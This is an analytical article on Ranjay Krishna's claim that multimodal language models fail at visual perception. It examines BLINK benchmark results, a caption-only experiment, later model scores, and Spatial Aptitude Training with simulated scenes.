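# Ranjay Krishna on what multimodal language models fail to perceive: BLINK, Spatial Aptitude Training and Perception Tokens

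## Krishna's claim that models see but do not perceive

A multimodal language model takes images as well as text as input. In early 2024 the best-known examples were GPT-4V, the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images, and Google's Gemini. Such models can describe a photograph, read the signs in it and answer questions about it. But the computer scientist Ranjay Krishna and his co-authors argue that they lack basic visual abilities, such as judging which of two marked points is nearer to the camera, and that popular tests hide this weakness.

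Krishna is an assistant professor at the University of Washington who works mainly on computer vision. He led the development of the Molmo family of multimodal models at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle non-profit. In March 2026, GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers* reported that he would join Microsoft's Superintelligence team and keep his university post. A later GeekWire report listed him among the researchers already there.

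Krishna's argument rests mainly on three co-authored papers. *BLINK* (Fu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test of visual perception. Xingyu Fu and Yushi Hu were equal first authors, and Krishna supervised the work with Wei-Chiu Ma. He also co-wrote the paper on Spatial Aptitude Training, which uses simulated scenes to teach models about space. *Perception Tokens Enhance Visual Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (Bigverdi, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model to reason with depth maps and boxes. Krishna is its last-named author, a position usually given to the supervisor.

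### How a multimodal model takes in an image

A multimodal model joins a vision encoder to a language model. The encoder cuts the picture into a grid of square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. In one common design, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Teaching AI to See*, an image 224 pixels on a side is cut into patches 16 pixels on a side, which yields 14 rows of 14 patches, or 196 visual tokens. (A token is the unit a language model reads and writes, usually a word or part of one.) An adapter converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can process alongside the words of the question. The language model then writes its answer as it would for any text.

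According to Fu and colleagues, researchers usually start with an existing encoder and language model. They freeze both, leaving their internal settings unchanged, and train the adapter on images matched with text. They then train the system on questions and answers about images. Since the LLaVA model was introduced, many of those questions and answers have come from another language model.

The models therefore learn mostly from words. Captions seldom record how far away a wall is, or whether a grey patch is grey paint or white paint in shadow, so training on captions does little to make a model keep track of either. This is a reason to expect the weakness Krishna describes, but it is not evidence that the weakness exists.

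### Recognition and perception

In this debate, recognition means naming the objects in an image, their attributes and any printed text. Perception means recovering the visual structure of the scene, such as its depth, which points match between two views, the shade of a surface regardless of the lighting, or how the camera moved.

This sense of "perceive" is narrower than the ordinary one, in which anybody who identifies a hummingbird has perceived it. Fu and colleagues don't keep to it strictly, since they treat recognition as one level of perception and their test includes counting objects and comparing styles of painting. Their subtitle's phrase "can see but not perceive" is best read as shorthand for models being good at naming things but poor at grasping structure.

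Fu and colleagues present the structural part as the original aim of computer vision. Early researchers tried to interpret an image as the projection of a three-dimensional scene; Fu and colleagues cite an MIT doctoral thesis from the early 1960s on the machine perception of solids. Projection loses information. A small object nearby and a large one far off can cover the same pixels, and a white wall in shade can come out as the same grey as a dark wall in sunlight. Researchers broke the problem into intermediate tasks that a system can do without naming anything in the picture: estimating depth, separating a surface's reflectance (the share of light it returns) from the illumination, matching points across views, and finding the part of an object that a hand could use.

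After large language models arrived, researchers turned to tasks that people can pose and answer in words. Fu and colleagues suggest that the older tasks might have lost ground because they are hard to put into words. For example, it is much easier to circle an exact point on a blank wall than to describe where it is. Their test uses circles and boxes, known as visual prompts.

The standard that models are supposed to meet is somewhat ambiguous. In the *BLINK* slides for the ECCV computer vision conference, Fu (2024) asks whether models "perceive the world as humans do". But a program can estimate depth correctly without working as a human eye and brain do. The test can measure only whether a system recovers the facts about the scene, and the argument does not require the system to do so in a human way.

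### The argument in steps

Put in order, the claims run as follows.

1. Popular benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions on which developers compare models, mix perception with general knowledge and verbal reasoning.
2. A high score on such a benchmark therefore does not show that a model perceives. The model may have recognised one object and worked out the rest from the text.
3. On questions that turn on visual structure, which a general description tends to leave out, models fall far behind people. People averaged 95.70% on BLINK and GPT-4V 51.26%, with chance level at 38.09%.
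4. The images do contain the answers. People find most of them within seconds, and specialist models, which are vision systems built for a single task, far outscore multimodal models on the tasks where Fu and colleagues tried them.
5. Multimodal models therefore need visual means of reasoning, such as sketches or depth maps, and not only words.

The conclusion about visual reasoning is the least secure of these. A specialist model's success proves that the information is in the pixels, but it doesn't show how a general model should extract it. The same evidence could mean that the general model needs a better encoder or more training on questions about depth. Fu and colleagues suggest more modestly that multimodal models may improve "given the correct data and training strategy", and they mention distillation, training a general model to reproduce the outputs of specialists. Showing that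 visual intermediates help would require experiments that use them.

### What the popular benchmarks measure

Fu and colleagues illustrate this mixture with MMBench, a widely used benchmark of multiple-choice questions about images. One question shows a bird and asks why this hummingbird is called ruby-throated. They point out that the only visual task is to recognise a hummingbird, and the language model does the rest. The question also contains the words "hummingbird" and "ruby-throated", so a reader who knows what a ruby looks like could make a good guess without the picture. Another question asks whether the person in the image is about to laugh or cry, which could be answered from a rough description of the face.

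In his 2025 talk *Visual Reasoning will be bigger than language reasoning*, Krishna makes the same complaint about MME, an early benchmark of yes-or-no questions. His slides label its examples as tests of geolocation, social relationships, forecasting and perhaps music theory. He still calls MME a good benchmark, and says that existing tests remain valuable even though they "conflate perception with general knowledge and reasoning". This is fair, because a user who wants to know about hummingbirds is well served by a model that combines a little vision with a lot of knowledge. But it is a mistake to read the score as a measure of perception.

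The way the questions were sourced makes the problem worse. According to Fu and colleagues, the perception questions in MMBench, MME and two similar benchmarks were mostly taken from older question-answering datasets or written by a GPT model from image captions. When a question is written from a caption, the caption is likely to contain the answer.

MMMU instead tests for expert-level ability, using questions that demand specialist knowledge. A wrong answer may reflect a gap in knowledge, a slip in reasoning or a misreading of the image, and the total score does not distinguish between these.

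### The caption experiment

Fu and colleagues tested the complaint by replacing the images with captions. GPT-4V wrote a dense caption, or long description, of each image without being given the question. The caption also described any visual prompts, including where each circle was. A text-only model, GPT-4-0125-preview, then had to answer the question from the caption alone. Fu and colleagues reasoned that if this "blind" model did as well as GPT-4V did with the images, the benchmark required no more vision than recognition, because captioning mostly involves recognition.

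The blind model beat GPT-4V by 5.7 percentage points on MMBench. On MMMU, it scored 47.2%, which was 9.6 points below GPT-4V but still well above chance. On BLINK, it scored at chance level.

The MMBench result is the strongest of the three. General captions written in advance contained enough information for the blind model to come out 5.7 points ahead, even though a caption can hardly contain more than the image it describes. But the experiment changed the model as well as the input, and GPT-4-0125-preview may simply have been better at answering questions from text. The 5.7-point gap therefore doesn't measure how much captions help, though the result does show that the images weren't needed once the captions existed.

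The interpretation is less certain for MMMU. Fu and colleagues conclude that captions carry a large portion of the visual information that the questions need. But some of the 47.2% may not depend on the captions, because a model with broad knowledge can answer some expert questions from their wording alone or by eliminating implausible options. A third condition, in which GPT-4 received the question without a caption, would help separate these explanations. The same control would clarify the MMBench result, where the hummingbird question suggests that the wording sometimes reveals the answer.

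The fall to chance on BLINK shows that these captions were insufficient, but it leaves open whether a better description would suffice. The captions came from the model whose perception is in doubt. When Fu and colleagues examined 140 of GPT-4V's mistakes on BLINK, they found that it had misplaced the circles in 20.0% of them and invented fine patterns or attributes in 24.2%. A caption with such errors would mislead even a capable reader. And a writer who does not know that the question will be about the distance of two points has no reason to mention that distance.

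The BLINK results still support part of the original inference. GPT-4V scored about 13 points above chance when it had the images, and the blind model lost that margin. GPT-4V therefore seems to have drawn information from the images that was missing from its captions or not there in usable form.

Later work suggests that models can do much better when given a better description of the image. *Don't Show Pixels, Show Cues* (2026) reports results on HardBLINK, a harder version of BLINK's relative-depth task in which the model must compare three, four or five marked points. GPT-5 Mini averaged 52.42% alone and 81.45% with "perception programs", which give the language model cues from vision tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 55.65% to 77.68%. The smallest model tested, InternVL3.5-2B, rose only from 29.57% to 32.25%, so the cues help little unless the model can reason with them. For the larger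 models, the results suggest that the main difficulty is extracting depth from the image rather than reasoning about it.

Fu and colleagues write that perceptual tasks "resist mediation through natural language". The caption experiment supports a weak reading of this statement, that present models do not reliably put the needed information into words when given an image, and that general captions do not contain it. The stronger reading, that words cannot carry the information, is false for relative depth, because the sentence "point A is two metres away and point B is three" is enough to determine which point is closer.

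### Krishna's later statements

Krishna has since made the argument in a series of talks, including a keynote at a NeurIPS workshop (Krishna 2024, *Prioritizing Perception in Multimodal Language Models*). The fullest is a 2025 talk on visual reasoning, whose slides are on the website of the Multimodal Spatial Intelligence workshop. ICCV, one of the main computer vision conferences, dates the workshop to 20 October 2025 on its *Multimodal Spatial Intelligence* page. In the talk, Krishna grants that today's models describe images well but says that most fundamental vision capabilities are "still out of reach".

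There is some reason to doubt the "still". The best multimodal model in the slides' summary of BLINK is GPT-4o, at about 60%, and OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, well over a year before the talk. The slides also include an example of models gaining a visual skill rather quickly. According to the slides, models were generally poor at pointing to things in an image, but after Ai2 released its training data for pointing, "Now, they all point!" Krishna offers no controlled comparison, so other causes are possible. But if the data caused the improvement, the example favours the view that models lack perceptual skills because few people have trained them in those skills.

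Krishna bases his remedy partly on the work of Barbara Tversky, a psychologist who has studied spatial thinking for five decades. He sums up her work as "Spatial understanding is the foundation of all intelligence," a sweeping claim in his own words. The examples that follow are more modest and more persuasive. People draw maps to give directions and diagrams to explain how to assemble furniture, and they add lines to a geometry problem to solve it. These examples show that drawing helps people think, but not that a machine must draw to judge depth. The specialist models in BLINK judge depth very well without making sketches to work from.

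In the talk, Krishna also makes a narrower claim that is easier to test. When a model has to say which of two points is closer, a sensible chain of thought (the intermediate steps it writes out before its answer) would begin with the depth at each point. But Krishna says that "expressing depth estimations in language leads to hallucinations", meaning that the model writes down depths that do not match the image. This is the weaker reading again, because it is about what models do when they put depth into words. Perception tokens are meant to solve this problem.

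Krishna had gone further by the spring of 2026. In a podcast interview with Heater (2026), *Ranjay Krishna on Why Robots Still Fail in the Real World*, he said he would be willing to bet that building robot models around a language model is "completely wrong". He drew on Maurice Merleau-Ponty, the French philosopher of embodiment, who held that a person sees a chair first as something to sit on and only then as a thing with a name. Krishna's laboratory is therefore exploring what he calls visual grounding models, which go from sensors to a representation defined by possible actions, with no language in between. He also said that robots lack the spatial ability to watch someone perform a task and work out how the task would look from the robot's position.

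Krishna presented his case against language as a bet, and he cited no experiment to support it in the interview. The case is also in tension with the remedy in his own papers. Perception tokens add visual structure to a language model's vocabulary, but the language model still does the reasoning, whereas the models he described to Heater would not use a language model at all.

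## The BLINK test: models compared with people and specialist systems

Most of the evidence that multimodal models lag behind people on visual structure comes from BLINK. Fu and colleagues built it by recasting 14 established computer vision tasks as 3,807 multiple-choice questions about 7,358 images. The questions are split evenly between a validation set and a test set. About half of the questions include a visual prompt, such as a pair of circles, and more than half use two or more images.

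Three tasks involve matching points between pictures. Visual correspondence means finding the same physical point in another view or in different light, semantic correspondence means finding the same part on a different object, and functional correspondence means finding the part used for the same action. Four tasks involve scene layout: relative depth, spatial relation, object localization (choosing the more accurate of two boxes) and multi-view reasoning (judging how the camera moved). Relative reflectance means judging which of two points is on the darker surface. The other six are counting, jigsaw, art style, visual similarity, forensic detection (telling a real photograph from synthetic ones) and an "IQ test" of visual pattern puzzles.

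### Where the right answers come from

The answers for the relative depth task come from an existing dataset called Depth in the Wild, in which people labelled the closer of two points in each image. A person's score on this task therefore measures agreement with other people's judgements rather than with measured distances.

The answers to the visual correspondence questions are more reliable because they are calculated. The HPatches dataset contains sets of images, each set showing one scene from different positions or in different light. For each pair of images, it includes a homography, a formula that converts a point's position in one image into its position in the other. Fu and colleagues picked a point in the first image, used the formula to find its match in the second, and added three other points as wrong options.

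For the camera motion task, Fu and colleagues took two random frames from a video of an object and calculated how the camera had moved between them. People find it hard to describe three-dimensional motion precisely, so the only answer choices are left and right.

### The 2024 results

GPT-4V scored highest of the 16 models that Fu and colleagues tested, and Gemini Pro came second at 45.72%. Since guessing alone earns more than a third of the marks, it is more informative to ask how far a model had got from chance towards people. For GPT-4V, that is its score minus chance, divided by the human score minus chance:

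(51.26 − 38.09) / (95.70 − 38.09) = 13.17 / 57.61 ≈ 0.23

So GPT-4V had covered about 23% of the distance, and by the same sum Gemini Pro had covered 13%.

Scores on individual tasks varied widely around the average. GPT-4V scored 83% on visual similarity, where chance is 50%, but only 37% on visual correspondence, where chance is 25% and people scored 99%. On object localization and the IQ test, it did no better than guessing.

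Some of the individual scores are imprecise because each task has only 117 to 172 test questions. On the 124 two-option depth questions, a model that guessed would usually score between 41% and 59%, so GPT-4V's 58.87% could be the result of guessing. Its 58.65% on camera motion is no stronger evidence of ability. Six other models scored exactly 41.35% on that task, and the two scores add up to 100%, as they would if GPT-4V always chose one option and the other six always chose the other. The overall average is much more precise, with a margin of error of about two points, so chance can't explain a 44-point gap. Some later work reports the uncertainty directly. *Why Far Looks Up* (2026), for example, gives 95% confidence intervals for its BLINK scores.

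The scores also depend on things other than perception. Only GPT-4V and Gemini Pro accepted several images at once, so Fu and colleagues pasted the images side by side for the other models. When they did the same for GPT-4V, its score on visual correspondence fell from 37% to 25%, which is chance level. The other models' scores on the eight multi-image tasks may therefore be too low. With a setting that made its answers more random, GPT-4V averaged only 38.15% per run, a drop that Fu and colleagues attributed to refusals such as "Sorry I cannot help".

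The human baseline is less precise than its two decimal places suggest, because the score for each task is the average of just two of the paper's co-authors. On the IQ test they answered only 100 questions between them and scored 80%, which Fu and colleagues warn may not reflect typical performance. Computer vision researchers are also not a random sample of people. This probably matters little for depth, where the public would be unlikely to score much below 99%. But it makes the size of the gap between people and models uncertain on the IQ test and on functional correspondence, where even the co-authors scored only 81%.

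### Specialist models

Fu and colleagues also ran specialist models on the validation questions for six of the tasks. Three of the models scored close to people. Depth Anything, which estimates the depth of every pixel, scored 97.58% on relative depth (people 99.59%). DIFT scored 96.51% on visual correspondence (people 99.56%). LoFTR, which matches points between images, scored 90.22% on camera motion (people 92.10%). On each of these three tasks, the best multimodal model scored 35 to 54 points below the specialist.

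On the other three tasks, the specialists beat the multimodal models but fell well short of people. DIFT scored 71% on semantic correspondence, the detector DIRE scored 69% on forensics, and Ordinal Shading scored 78% on reflectance, while people scored between 95% and 100%. So in 2024 machines could already solve three of the 14 tasks and partly solve three more. For the remaining eight, there was no specialist to compare.

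The comparison is also a little unfair to the general models. Once Depth Anything has produced its depth map, a few lines of code can compare the values at the two circled points. A multimodal model has to understand the question and find the circles before it can judge the depth, and it can fail at any of these steps.

### GPT-4V's mistakes

Fu and colleagues examined 140 GPT-4V mistakes, ten from each task. Apart from the misplaced circles, the appendix attributes 28.5% of the mistakes to missing small regions or edges and 14.3% to confusing spatial relations such as left and right. Only 12.9% were reasoning errors, in which GPT-4V read the image and the question correctly but drew the wrong conclusion. Another 6.4% were refusals.

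The low share of reasoning errors supports the view that perception was the main problem. However, the examiners could judge only what GPT-4V wrote, and a model's explanation may not match how it reached its answer. Taking ten mistakes from every task also gives the easier tasks more weight than a random sample of errors would.

The mistakes of LLaVA, an open family of models, provide a second piece of evidence. The versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters got 1,187 and 1,147 questions wrong, and 899 of these were the same. The overlap would have been about 715 if their errors had been unrelated. The 7-billion version shared 959 mistakes with a LLaVA model built on a different language model, but 655 with GPT-4V. Fu and colleagues conclude that the vision encoder largely determines which questions a model gets wrong. That is plausible, although the LLaVA models share much of their training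 as well as their encoder.

### What newer models have closed

Scores have risen a great deal since then. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives 72.1% for Seed1.5-VL, 70.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 65.9% for GPT-4o. Later that year, *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported 68.0% for GPT-5 and 76.0% for a preview version of Gemini 3 Pro. The Gemini 3 Pro preview's score is about 66% of the way from chance to human accuracy.

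Wizwand's *Visual Perception on Blink 41 (val)*, which collects results from elsewhere, listed Gemini 3 Pro at 87.4% in January 2026, about eleven points above the 76.0% figure. Its figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro (73.7%) and GPT-5 (66.5%) are close to those of Cai and colleagues, so the disagreement is specific to Gemini 3 Pro. The list may come from *Molmo2* (2026), an Ai2 paper that compares many of the same models. For its video tests, *Molmo2* used developers' published scores where possible and warned that the details of such evaluations are sometimes not public. Set-up clearly affects scores. *Visual-OPSD* (2026) has GPT-4o at 60.28%, more than five points below the figure in the Seed report. But eleven points is a large gap to attribute to set-up. The 76.0% is the safer figure to use because it comes with a score for every task.

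The table compares those task scores with the 2024 results, starting with the smallest remaining gaps. The scores for people and GPT-4V come from the test questions. The specialists' scores come from the validation questions, and Gemini 3 Pro's probably do too, so differences of a few points mean little.

| Task | Chance | People | GPT-4V (2024) | Specialist (2024) | Gemini 3 Pro (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
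| Forensic detection | 25 | 100.0 | 30.3 | 68.9 | 98.5 |
| Visual correspondence | 25 | 99.4 | 37.2 | 96.5 | 95.9 |
| Spatial relation | 50 | 98.3 | 72.0 | – | 93.0 |
| Visual similarity | 50 | 96.7 | 83.1 | – | 88.9 |
| Relative depth | 50 | 99.2 | 58.9 | 97.6 | 90.3 |
| Art style | 50 | 95.3 | 78.6 | – | 86.3 |
| Object localization | 50 | 98.0 | 50.4 | – | 85.2 |
| Functional correspondence | 25 | 80.8 | 31.5 | – | 66.9 |
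| Counting | 25 | 93.8 | 60.8 | – | 77.5 |
| Jigsaw | 50 | 99.0 | 62.7 | – | 77.3 |
| Semantic correspondence | 25 | 96.1 | 30.0 | 71.2 | 72.7 |
| Camera motion | 50 | 92.5 | 58.7 | 90.2 | 57.9 |
| IQ test | 25 | 80.0 | 24.7 | – | 42.0 |
| Relative reflectance | 33.3 | 95.1 | 38.8 | 77.6 | 32.1 |

The gap has essentially closed on forensic detection and visual correspondence, and it is small on spatial relation and relative depth. The visual correspondence result is the most informative, because matching an exact point across two views is the kind of task Fu and colleagues thought hard to put into words. In forensic detection, all the fake images came from one generator, Stable Diffusion XL, so a model that spots them may still miss fakes from a newer one. Gemini 3 Pro's 98.5% also shows that general models can outperform the 2024 specialists, which Fu and colleagues had suggested using as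 a rough upper limit. BLINK's questions have been public since 2024, so some of the improvement may come from models having seen them in training.

Scores on the reflectance task have not improved. Of the 25 models Cai and colleagues list, Grok 4 did best on it with 40.3%, which a model could reach by guessing. Since people agree on the answers and a specialist system scored 78%, this is now the clearest case on BLINK of models failing to recover something that is in the image.

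On the camera motion questions, Gemini 3 Pro scored 57.9%, GPT-5 scored 40.6%, and a range of smaller models in *Think3D* (2026) scored between 44% and 53%. Cai and colleagues raised an open model with 8 billion parameters, InternVL3-8B, from 44.4% to 90.2% by training it on about eight million examples, many of them about space. These included the Spatial Aptitude Training data that Krishna co-created. The improvement suggests that such models can learn the skill but that their earlier training data lacked it. But the same data lowered the score of a Qwen model from 54.1% to 32.3%, and that of a smaller InternVL3 from 59.4% to 6.0%. Guessing would score about 50% because each question has two options, so if the smaller InternVL3 was answering in the right format, it could tell the two directions apart but had their labels the wrong way round.

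### Markers and rankings

Another objection to BLINK is that the circles affect the scores. Fu and colleagues tested this at the outset by varying the circles' radius (5, 10 or 15 pixels) and colour on three tasks. GPT-4V did better with red than with grey on all three, while the best size depended on the task. They chose 10 pixels because it worked best on average, which if anything favoured GPT-4V.

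Feng, Lian and colleagues (2025) tested this more extensively in *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile*. They tested nine models on relative depth and semantic correspondence, using 16 marker styles that varied in size, shape, colour or label. On BLINK's depth questions, changing only the style moved some models' scores by up to about 15 points. No style was best for every model. On the larger question sets that Feng and colleagues built, at least one style made a statistically significant difference for each model.

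Their most striking example is InternVL3-8B. With the default red circle as the marker, it tied for fourth place on BLINK depth. It fell to eighth with square markers and rose to third, above Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a larger label. All the scores in the example are consistent with a set of 85 questions. If that is the size of the set, the rise came from only one more right answer for InternVL3-8B and one fewer for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fall, from 76.47% to 63.53%, would be 11 fewer right answers, which is harder to dismiss.

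Small samples make model rankings unstable even when the markers stay the same. Feng and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of 100 questions from their larger pool, and the order of the models changed considerably from one set to the next. Saving the images at a different JPEG quality, a change people would hardly notice, also reshuffled the rankings on BLINK depth but caused only one swap on the older benchmark MME. The researchers recommend averaging over several marker styles, publishing clean images with the coordinates of the points, and treating models with overlapping confidence intervals as tied.

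This is a good reason to ignore small differences between models on BLINK. It weakens the comparison with people much less, because a 15-point swing could not have closed a 44-point gap. The instability might even support Krishna's claim, since the distance to a wall does not depend on whether the mark on it is round or square. But a model that loses track of the marker, as GPT-4V sometimes did, would show the same instability even if it judged depth well. A low score on a question with markers could therefore reflect either poor depth perception or trouble locating the markers.

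### Newer tests of easy questions

As models improved on BLINK, researchers wrote new tests. *BLINK-Twice* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses 345 photographs that are misleading at first glance, such as a golf ball that looks enormous because it is near the lens, or a man whose hair seems to include the tree behind him. The researchers also used GPT-4o to edit some of the photographs so that the misleading impression became true, which added 103 images. The test has 896 yes-or-no questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the 20 models tested. It answered 66.7% of single questions correctly, but got both questions about an image right only 47.0% of the time, and all four questions about a matched pair of images 26.9% of the time. Random guessing would score 50%, 25% and about 6%.

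The stricter scores help expose models that lean towards one answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was right on 68.0% of the questions whose answer was "no" and 13.4% of those whose answer was "yes", so it seems to have answered "no" to most questions. Ye and colleagues also found that models improved when they looked at the image again during a conversation. However, BLINK-Twice tests the ability to reconsider a first impression as much as it tests perception, since many of its pictures briefly fool people too.

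*Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured reliability instead. Its 544 easy questions, some with images, are arranged in groups of four close variants. One involves counting the coffee mugs that have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest consistency score, 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

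A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors that fall at random, will get four answers in a row right about 89% of the time, so the drop is less alarming than it may look. More relevant to Krishna's claim, visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less there than on text. This fits the idea that reasoning can't recover information a model failed to pick up from the image. The finding is limited because Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had got wrong, and because a category's share of errors depends partly on how many questions it contains. Their examples of visual perception, counting mugs and naming the colours of letters, are also closer to recognition than to depth or reflectance.

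Other researchers have found questions that are easy for people but that the best models almost always get wrong. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) has 85 questions that involve scanning an image or tracing a path through it. Three people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5 scored 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. Five questions per task are too few to measure any single skill reliably, but the overall gap is far too large to be chance. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also reports consistent weaknesses, using 2,876 questions chosen because people can easily answer them. Frontier models can score anywhere from 4% to 98% on questions that people find easy, depending on who chooses the questions, so no single percentage measures how far their perception falls short of ours.

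## Spatial Aptitude Training: what simulated scenes teach a model

Tests such as BLINK measure a gap between models and people but not its cause. One possible cause is that the models' training data contain too few questions about space. Krishna and his co-authors tested this idea with Spatial Aptitude Training, which generates the missing questions, with answers, from simulated apartments. *SAT*, by Ray, Ehsani and colleagues, describes the method. They posted the paper in December 2024, and it appeared at COLM, a conference on language modelling, in 2025. If training on simulated scenes makes a model better at judging real photographs, a lack of suitable data is at least part of the problem.

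The published dataset has about 175,000 questions. Roughly 127,000 are static questions about where things are, and the other 48,000 are dynamic questions about how the arrangement changes when the viewer or an object moves. Earlier spatial benchmarks contained mostly static questions.

### How the simulator produces a question

The apartments come from ProcTHOR, a collection of computer-generated homes furnished from a stock of about 1,000 objects. In each apartment, the program tries 20 random camera positions and keeps the one with the most objects in view. It has the coordinates of every object, so it can answer a static question by comparing them. People wrote short descriptions of some objects, such as "brown wooden chair", so that a question could refer to a specific one. The program can then produce new scenes and questions without further human labelling.

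For a dynamic question, the program takes an action in the simulator and computes the answer from the result. There are five types:

- Egocentric movement: given two frames, how did the camera move between them?
- Object movement: did anything move between the frames, and which way? Sometimes the camera moves too, so the model has to separate the two motions.
- Perspective taking: would an object be to the left or right of someone standing at a marked point and facing a given way?
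- Goal aiming: which way should the viewer turn to face an object?
- Action consequence: would turning and stepping forward bring the viewer closer to an object, or leave the viewer facing it?

A perspective question shows how the calculation works. Suppose the camera is at the origin, looking along the z-axis, with x increasing to the right. The program picks a point in the image, marks it with an X and traces a ray to find its position in the room, say x = 0, z = 3 metres. A lamp stands at x = −1, z = 4, so it appears on the left of the picture. The question is whether the lamp would be to the left or right of someone at the X who is facing 90 degrees to the left.

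The program moves its viewpoint to the X and measures the lamp from there, which gives (−1, 1). It then rotates the coordinates so that the new viewing direction becomes the z-axis:

x′ = x cos a − z sin a  
z′ = x sin a + z cos a

Here, a is the viewer's clockwise rotation, −90 degrees in this case, so x′ = 1 and z′ = 1. A positive x′ means right, so the lamp is ahead and to the right. A model that uses the lamp's position in the picture will wrongly answer "left". The same coordinates also work for goal-aiming questions, because the angle to an object is arctan(x′/z′).

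### What the trained models could do

Ray and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, LLaVA-1.5-13B and LLaVA-Video-7B, mixing in some of the models' original training examples to preserve their other skills. On the simulated dynamic test, LLaVA-1.5-13B's score rose from 51.1%, about chance, to 87.7%. Graduate students scored 92.8% on a sample of 200 simulated questions.

This is the largest gain in the paper and probably the least informative, since the same generator wrote the training and test questions. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract 3D Perception for Spatial Intelligence in Vision-Language Models*, later tested GPT-5, which scored 72.5% on a sample of the simulated questions and 80.1% on SAT's real photographs. The trained LLaVA model scored 87.7% in simulation but only 54.9% on real photographs, so much of its simulated score must reflect familiarity with the simulator.

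The static results on real images are better evidence. On CV-Bench, a test of counting, position, depth and distance, LLaVA-1.5-13B rose from 51.7% to 75.6%. Its average on three BLINK tasks rose from 57.1% to 64.6%. Nearly all of that gain came from relative depth, which rose from 56.4% to 76.6%, while spatial relation rose 2.8 points and camera motion fell 0.7. Ray and colleagues point out that BLINK includes spatial relations, such as "looking away", that their simulated scenes don't contain.

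Ray and colleagues tested dynamic reasoning on real images with 150 two-option questions about photographs. LLaVA-1.5-13B rose from 41.6% to 54.9%, and LLaVA-Video-7B rose from 53.5% to 63.4%. Guessing on 150 such questions would usually give a score between 42% and 58%, so 54.9% does not show that LLaVA-1.5-13B could do the task. Ray and colleagues averaged the results over both orders of the options, which narrows that range a little, but not enough to exclude 54.9%. LLaVA-Video-7B's 63.4% is well outside the range.

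The starting score of 41.6% is slightly below chance. Ray and colleagues explain that models often report the current view, as in the lamp example, which leads to wrong answers on dynamic questions because the correct side tends to switch. The same habit may explain why an untrained model called Bagel scored only 34.9% on SAT's perspective questions in *Imaginative Perception Tokens Enhance Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026), which tests training with imagined views. LLaVA-1.5-13B's 13-point gain could therefore mean that training removed this habit without teaching the model a working skill to replace it.

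After training on SAT, LLaVA-1.5-13B improved or held steady on two general question-answering tests, but its score on a third, GQA, fell from 78.6% to 71.8%. Ray and colleagues describe its general abilities as maintained, which slightly overstates the result.

### Which data helped

If models lack only spatial examples, any large set of them might be enough. Ray and colleagues compared SAT with two sets of questions about real images. For the first, they ran the depth estimator Depth Anything on photographs in which people had already drawn boxes around objects, and used the results to write 225,000 questions in SAT's format. For the second, they turned human-labelled relationships between objects into 200,000 questions such as "Is the cat touching the sofa?" The table shows LLaVA-1.5-13B's accuracy after training on each set.

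| Training data | Real dynamic questions | CV-Bench | BLINK (three tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 41.6 | 51.7 | 57.1 |
| Real images, estimated depth | 45.1 | 54.5 | 53.1 |
| Real images, human labels | 45.4 | 55.9 | 44.7 |
| SAT, static only | 46.0 | 66.4 | 63.0 |
| SAT, static and dynamic | 54.9 | 75.6 | 64.6 |

Training on simulated images worked better than training on real ones, even though the tests use real photographs. Ray and colleagues attribute this to accurate labels. If most of a lake lies behind a tree but some of its water is in front, a program that labels a photograph using boxes and estimated depth can get the order wrong. To check how much accuracy matters, the team reversed 20% of the answers in the SAT data. Performance fell by 10% on CV-Bench and 18% on BLINK.

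The comparison is less fair to the human labels than it looks. The model trained on them has a low BLINK average because it scored 3.0% on camera motion, so far below chance that it suggests reversed or unusable answers rather than bad perception. The same model scored 61.3% on relative depth, better than with no added data. Ray and colleagues also acknowledge that more careful filtering might improve the estimated-depth questions.

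The benefit of dynamic questions is also less general than the table suggests. They clearly help a model answer other dynamic questions, but their effect on static ones depends on the model. Because the combined set is larger than the static set, Ray and colleagues ran a further comparison with the total fixed at 127,000 questions. Replacing some static questions with dynamic ones raised LLaVA-1.5-13B from 40.1% to 51.3% on the real dynamic questions, but only from 73.4% to 76.0% on CV-Bench. LLaVA-Video-7B needed the dynamic questions to improve on the real dynamic ones, but did slightly better on CV-Bench with static questions alone (81.2% against 78.4%). Small differences between training runs deserve little weight, because the static-only LLaVA-1.5-13B scored seven points higher on CV-Bench here than in the table, apparently with the same amount of data.

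### Scores that need no looking

After static-only training, LLaVA-1.5-13B's score on BLINK's camera motion task rose from 45.1% to 55.6%, but Ray and colleagues report that always answering "moved right" earns the same score. The model trained on both kinds of question scored 44.4%, which it would also get by always answering "moved left". Neither score is evidence that the model saw any motion. LLaVA-Video-7B's gain on the task, from 39.1% to 48.1%, is not evidence either, because it only brought the model to chance.

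Ray and colleagues asked the questions about their real photographs with the options in both orders, which exposes a model that always picks the first option but not one that always answers "right". To detect that bias, a test needs equal numbers of each answer, or pairs of images for which the correct answer differs.

Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, looked for subtler shortcuts of this kind. (Ellis Brown is also a co-author of the SAT paper.) They split a benchmark's questions into five parts, trained a text-only model on the wording and answers of four, and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until they had tested every part. On CV-Bench, the average probability the model gave to the right option rose from 47.3% to 60.3%, partly because the answers follow patterns. Books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 depth questions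 that mention them, and a bookcase is the closer object in none of 42.

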